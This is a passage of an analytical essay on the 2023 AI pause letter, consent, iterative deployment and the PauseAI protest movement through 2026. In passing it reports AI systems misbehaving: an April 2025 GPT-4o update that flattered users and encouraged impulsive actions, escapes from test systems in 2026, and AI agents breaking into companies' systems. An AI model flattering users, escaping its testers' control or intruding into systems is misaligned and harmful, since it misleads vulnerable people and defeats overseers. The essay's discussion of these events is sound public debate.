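Van de Poel and Häggström both replace individual consent with a collective decision. Van de Poel wants approval by democratically legitimate bodies, and he also requires fairness and a right to withdraw so that a majority cannot sacrifice a minority. Häggström wants elections in which the risks of AI are central to the campaigns and voters understand them, and he wrote in 2025 that neither condition held. Collective approval is a more defensible standard than universal consent, but it is less clear when a society has met it. A company could say that elected governments know about its products and have chosen to allow them. That is weak approval, since legislators who have not decided anything have not weighed the risk, but it is how societies have accepted most technologies.

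A pause would also affect people who never agreed to it. Someone with an untreatable disease might reasonably want AI research to go faster. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would not halt AI development over a risk of extinction below 2 per cent, because other dangers threaten humanity and AI might help avert them. If everyone affected by AI can veto its development, then everyone affected by a pause should be able to veto the pause, and the principle would rule out both. Supporters of a pause can reply that society can usually make up for a delay but cannot recover from extinction. That is a good reason to be more careful about building AI than about waiting, but it depends on which mistake is worse rather than on consent, and it does not help patients who die during the delay.

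### The case for releasing early

OpenAI has a different answer to unpredictable effects, called iterative deployment. A company releases successive models to the public to learn from their use and correct faults. In April 2023, two weeks after the letter's date, OpenAI argued that no amount of laboratory testing can reveal every way people will use or abuse a model. It therefore proposed to release models cautiously to a steadily widening group and improve the safeguards as it learned. Earlier that year, Altman had said that gradual releases also give institutions time to adapt and write rules while the systems are still fairly weak.

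This is a serious argument, and it shares a premise with the case against the companies, that only use can reveal a model's effects. If that is true, withholding a model postpones the discovery without making it safer. A company that spent five years improving its models in private would eventually release a much stronger system to an unprepared public, which would be a larger experiment than a series of small releases. Early release also lets outsiders find faults that the company has missed or would prefer not to mention. OpenAI could draw on its experience in 2019, when it held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use it for disinformation and spam. Struckman and Kupiec cite its report from that year, which found no strong evidence of misuse up to then.

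The literature on social experiments is more favourable to OpenAI than critics who borrow its vocabulary might expect. Like OpenAI, van de Poel recommends gradual introduction, monitoring and correction. He also warns that forecasting draws attention to thrilling but unlikely disasters, and Mollen suggests that superintelligence may be one of them. Mollen wrote that in 2024, and the escapes from OpenAI's test systems in 2026 have made it harder to defend. Van de Poel would disagree with the companies about the conditions for experimenting. He allows experiments on society when a public body has approved them and the subjects have some say, whereas OpenAI decides for itself when to release a model and to whom.

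Education offers the clearest picture of how gradual testing could work. *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, 2025) adapts van de Poel's conditions for schools. Researchers would first explore a teaching tool's likely effects with the people it concerns, then test a prototype on a small scale, and only then run larger trials in ordinary classrooms. Testing would be stricter the more control a teacher gives the software. If early trials show that schools are becoming dependent on a tool, an ethics committee might have to refer the next stage to a public body. Researchers can ask for consent because they know who the pupils are. This procedure is much slower than a product launch, and competition makes it hard for a company to adopt alone. Harari and colleagues argued that a race to dominate the market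 should not set the pace.

Learning by trial and error also requires that society survive the errors. Benjamin Rosman, another signatory, told Struckman and Kupiec that developers normally release something, see what goes wrong and revise it, but that with AI there might be a case where "you only have one shot at getting something right." Häggström points out that if a company accepts a 2 per cent chance of extinction with each new model, the chance of surviving n releases is 0.98ⁿ, assuming the risks are independent. That chance falls below one half at the 35th release. Aaronson proposed 2 per cent for AI development as a whole, so this result does not follow from his position, but it could apply to a company that judges each release separately. Iterative deployment is therefore much easier to defend for faults that appear early and do limited damage.

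### The GPT-4o update

A fault of roughly that kind appeared in an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered users excessively and praised bad ideas. OpenAI later acknowledged that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April and published two explanations over the following days. Among other changes, it had trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery.

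OpenAI did well on van de Poel's condition that an experimenter be able and willing to stop. It adjusted the model's instructions within about two days and restored the previous version soon afterwards. Its monitoring caught the problem quickly, with help from users who posted absurd examples online.

OpenAI did less well at learning what it could before release. It had no specific test for flattery among those it used to approve a launch. Some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because its other results looked good. Those results included an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of users who still have the old one. This was an experiment in the strict sense, with a comparison group and a measured outcome. It was also the kind of small early release that OpenAI's theory recommends.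 Its results were misleading because users tended to like the flattering model, and learning from use works badly when users enjoy the harmful behaviour.

OpenAI fell well short on consent. The people in the A/B test had accepted ChatGPT's general terms, but they had not agreed to this particular trial after hearing its risks. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce the update before releasing it to everyone else. No public body approved it. Users could withdraw by leaving ChatGPT, but they could hardly leave over a change they did not know about. A partner or colleague affected by a user's impulsive decision could not withdraw at all.

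The risk was also unfairly distributed. Someone who asked for help with a spreadsheet had little to lose from a compliment, but someone in distress might act on the advice they received, and restoring the old model could not undo that. OpenAI admitted that it had paid too little attention to how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It promised to treat such behaviour by a model as a reason to block future launches, and to let some users opt in to testing before a release. Opt-in testing would bring the company closer to having its testers' consent, but not the consent of other people affected by what testers do with the advice.

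## How protesters and later petitions used the letter's words

Some of the people who signed the 2023 letter disagreed with most of it. That spring, for a course at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories to ask why they had signed. They wrote to the first hundred with public email addresses and to nearly every early signatory connected to MIT. Thirty-seven people contributed, and 21 of them gave interviews.

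Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, who runs a British research firm, doubted that any signatory expected one. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole text. Most did not expect the catastrophes that parts of the letter describe.

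They agreed that AI development was moving too fast and wanted developers, regulators and the public to pay attention. Peter Reiner, who teaches psychiatry at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter made it somewhat easier for companies to justify being cautious. Despite his objections, Vardi valued it as the first public statement from many technology leaders that AI is too important to leave to the free market.

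A signature is therefore poor evidence that someone thought AI companies were running giant experiments. A few signatories came close to saying so. Arvind Tiwary complained that developers build the leading systems with "trial and error and no theory", and Alessandro Saffiotti, a roboticist at Örebro University, wanted to warn people about the "uncontrolled development and use" of language models. Saffiotti's phrase is closer to an accusation of uncontrolled experimentation than anything in the letter, but he spoke only for himself.

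The sample is small and self-selected. About three quarters of the people Struckman and Kupiec emailed did not contribute, and signatories with reservations may have been more eager to explain themselves. The study also provides little evidence about the tens of thousands who signed later. But a few counterexamples are enough to show that some people signed without accepting the text, let alone its title.

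### PauseAI and the first protests

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded the campaign group PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. The name keeps "Pause" and "AI" from the letter's title but drops "Giant" and "Experiments". The group's stated goal, a temporary pause on training the most powerful general AI systems, is close to the letter's demand.

That month, PauseAI supporters protested outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. In their call for the protest, the organisers quoted the letter's demand for a pause and its sentence about an "out-of-control race", but not its title. They also went further than the letter by asking for a global moratorium on developing systems more powerful than GPT-4, without mentioning a six-month length.

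The organisers hoped for up to 30 people. In *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), Joseph Miller, now director of PauseAI UK, remembers that only he and Alistair Stewart came. The two men set up a table and handed out academic papers and chocolate brownies, Jones reported in *Warning… 'governments are racing ahead' with AI*. *Watch out! The robots are coming* (Foot, 2023), published in the local paper that week, reported that campaigners had called AI as great a threat to the human race as climate change.

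PauseAI held protests in several countries that October. Before the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November, Campaign for AI Safety (2023) paid for a few billboards in London asking for "a pause on AI scaling". "Scaling" means making models bigger, so the slogan kept the idea of "giant", though most people won't look at a billboard long enough to work that out.

On 13 May 2024, a week before the next summit, supporters protested in thirteen countries. *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024) reports that 20 or so gathered outside the government's technology department in London, chanting "stop the race, it's not safe". They wanted governments to freeze the development of new frontier models until companies agreed to thorough safety evaluations. The letter had asked for a pause of at least six months. Tying the pause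 to safety evaluations is an improvement, because a company can wait out six months without making anything safer. In San Francisco, protesters carried signs reading "When in doubt, pause".

In February 2025, around 20 people met in Parliament Square while governments prepared for a summit in Paris, and called for an international "AI Pause Treaty". Miller told Jones, "Governments are racing ahead with no consent from society." Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American organisation, has also objected that AI companies impose risks on people without their consent. Miller's complaint is harder to answer, because a government that has joined the race is less credible when it gives approval on the public's behalf.

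### The marches of 2026

The protests stayed small until 28 February 2026, when PauseAI marched in London with several other organisations, including Pull the Plug, a new group concerned mainly with the present harms of AI. PauseAI had advertised the event as the first coalition march of AI activist groups.

Estimates of the turnout differ. PauseAI's press release (2026) gives a count of more than 300 people. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* gives an estimate of 300 at the peak and Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day. A participant also guessed 300, with a range of 200 to 500, in *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Only Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) gives the figure as "thousands", which is almost certainly wrong because the organisers had every reason to claim thousands if thousands had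 come.

The marchers' main demand was milder than the letter's. They wanted the chief executives of the leading AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause, as a first step towards binding international rules. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said he would support one in principle. An executive can make this statement without delaying any training runs, though a public promise would make it easier for rivals to agree on a pause later.

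According to the LessWrong participant, about half the placards came from PauseAI, including "if you can't steer, don't race". Perhaps a third carried Pull the Plug's name or pictures of sad electrical sockets. Marchers chanted "Pause AI! 'Cause we don't wanna die!", but also "Stop the slop!" and "Whose tech? Our tech!" The participant, who feared extinction but was otherwise fairly optimistic about AI, disliked much of this and thought general hostility to big technology companies had obscured the message. Transformer's reporter saw the same mixture as the possible start of a mass movement.

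Afterwards the marchers sat in small groups to discuss what should happen to AI. One group reported that everyone could agree on letting people hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp. This is a demand for the right to withdraw, which the philosophers of social experiments also consider essential, though it sounds trivial beside human extinction.

*AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (Dada, 2026) reports that nearly 200 people marched in San Francisco in March, from Anthropic's headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and xAI, under the banner "Stop the AI Race". They wanted the leading laboratories to pause together, and asked companies to commit publicly to pausing if the risks became too great. The letter similarly called for all key actors to stop at once.

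Public interest rose sharply in September, after AI agents broke into companies' systems and Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI's campaign within days. Outside Downing Street, Miller told the paper, "We are just asking not to develop the next generation of AI." This wording has an advantage over "more powerful than GPT-4", a limit that the leading companies passed long ago. Its disadvantage is that "next generation" refers to newer systems after each release, so the demand would no longer cover a system once it had been released.

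More sign-ups did not always bring more people onto the streets. Two days later, only about two dozen protesters came to a "Stop the AI Race" rally at a technology conference in San Francisco, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026). KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reports that about two dozen people stood outside OpenAI's offices on 20 October during a national walkout. Both events were on weekdays, when fewer people are free, and the walkout also had rallies in 50 American cities and campuses. Irreplaceable, a group founded by climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unions, organised the walkout to demand a freeze while the public and Congress set rules.

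The largest reported turnout was around 1,000 people, at a PauseAI rally on 21 November, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). PauseAI called it its largest rally yet. The protesters demanded a moratorium on advanced AI until there were verifiable safety protocols and democratic controls. Two weeks later, hundreds marched to Downing Street with Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug, carrying placards that read "Stop AI before it stops us".

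The placards at that last march were more radical than the organisers' demands. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* asks for democratic oversight and regulation, not a pause. The group wants to pull the plug on technology companies' undemocratic control of AI, so someone who knew only its name could mistake its aim, much as someone who read only the letter's title could mistake the letter's.

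### Why "pause" spread and "experiment" did not

The word "experiment" does not appear in any of the slogans that reporters and participants recorded at these protests, or in the demands in PauseAI's press release or Irreplaceable's campaign. Reporters write down only a few of the placards they see, so somebody may well have carried one about an experiment on humanity, but it was not a common slogan. The comparison has continued to appear mainly in essays and in interviews such as Yampolskiy's.

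"Pause" is easier to use because it is an instruction, while "experiment" describes what companies are doing without explaining what is wrong with it. "Experiment" also implies that the outcome is unknown, which doesn't fit most of the protesters' messages. One of the illustrators at the February march made a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". She thought companies had already taken her work, so the harm was not uncertain to her. People who chant that they don't want to die are not stressing uncertainty either. "When in doubt, pause" comes closest to the reasoning behind the letter's title, though it doesn't include the word "experiment".

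Protesters have also used Russian roulette as an image for exposing people to a risk they did not choose. At the May 2024 protest in London, Anthony Bailey held a sign comparing the human race to the game. PauseAI's press release for the February 2026 march quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who helped with the 2023 letter, describing the race to superintelligence as "playing Russian roulette with everyone on the planet". The comparison shows more clearly than "experiment" what could go wrong, and it removes any suggestion of scientific purpose. But it also implies odds of about one in six, so anyone who thinks the true chance is far smaller can reject it for that reason alone.

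The word "consent" has not spread nearly as far as "pause", but the idea behind it has. At the February march, a spokesperson for Pull the Plug said of politicians' plans for AI that "we didn't get any say in it". In its account, Extinction Rebellion UK asks for a pause so that people can "decide together what we are building". Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* calls for the people, rather than the heads of technology companies, to determine the future of AI. One sign outside OpenAI in October read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech".

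That sign resembles the letter's line about "unelected tech leaders", though the protester may never have read the letter. All these slogans are demands for a collective decision, which a legislature could make. None would give each individual a veto, but they don't specify what happens if the public votes to go ahead.

### Four rival demands

Other campaigners replaced the letter's verb, "pause", its object, "giant AI experiments", or both. On 29 March 2023, a week after the letter's date, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in TIME that pausing was not enough and that "we need to shut it all down". In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier".

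| Demand | What is to stop | Who must act | When it may resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | AI laboratories, or governments if the laboratories do not act quickly | After at least six months |
| "Shut it all down" | All new large training runs | Governments worldwide | No date; the moratorium is indefinite |
| Superintelligence statement | Developing superintelligence | Not specified | After broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable, and strong public support |
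| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet | The US government, through an international effort | Not applicable |

Yudkowsky's version best fits the belief that the next large run might kill everyone, because delaying such a run by only six months would make little sense. He thought the letter asked for too little, so he did not sign it. But a permanent stop requires permanent enforcement, and he accepted that governments might have to bomb an unauthorised data centre, which many people who could support a short pause could not accept. He kept the letter's concern with size but dropped the modest demand that had let Vardi and others sign despite their doubts.

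The 2025 statement targets superintelligence rather than the chatbots and medical tools that people already use, so it can appeal to someone who likes AI and fears only its most extreme form. It also makes public support a condition for going ahead, so the demand includes something like collective consent. But its limit is vaguer than the 2023 letter's. A laboratory could at least roughly compare a planned model with GPT-4, but it cannot tell in advance which training run will produce superintelligence. Companies could keep building stronger systems and insist each time that they had not reached it.

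"Pacing the Frontier" softened the verb "pause" the most. It asks the US government to support the development of tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026) explained in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the letter asks only to make slowing down possible later, not for anyone to slow down now. The letter's opening, reprinted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives the reason that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and nobody can predict exactly how much that would speed up progress.

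The milder wording attracted people whom the 2023 letter had not. Stan lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among 1,134 signatories on the day of publication, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the text. Willison reports 1,324 signatures a few days later. Unlike most of the 2023 signatories, these leaders could slow a training run. But the milder wording creates no immediate obligation, so a company can endorse the letter and start its largest run the same day without breaking its word.

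### What polls can and cannot settle

Polling is little help in choosing between these wordings. Campaign for AI Safety reported a 2023 British poll by the pollster YouGov and Control AI, which campaigns for strict regulation. In it, 60 per cent supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans, and 74 per cent thought it crucial to prevent AI from exceeding human abilities. Those results are encouraging for supporters of the 2025 statement, but a ban on smarter-than-human AI is different from a six-month pause on training. People can also support a ban in a survey without giving it much thought or caring enough to march.

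A better test would divide a large sample at random, describe the same policy to each group in different words, and compare the levels of support. One group might read that companies should pause training, another that they should stop experimenting on the public. No published survey appears to have tested the "experiment" wording this way. Research by Social Change Lab, mentioned in Transformer, found that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, but it compared issues, not ways of describing a pause.

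PauseAI's history suggests that wording may matter less than campaigners hope. The group used the same two-word slogan for more than three years and mostly drew small crowds. Miller told Foot that "suddenly the message clicks," but the message had hardly changed. The group's sudden growth in September 2026 followed the hacking incidents and Coxon's resignation.
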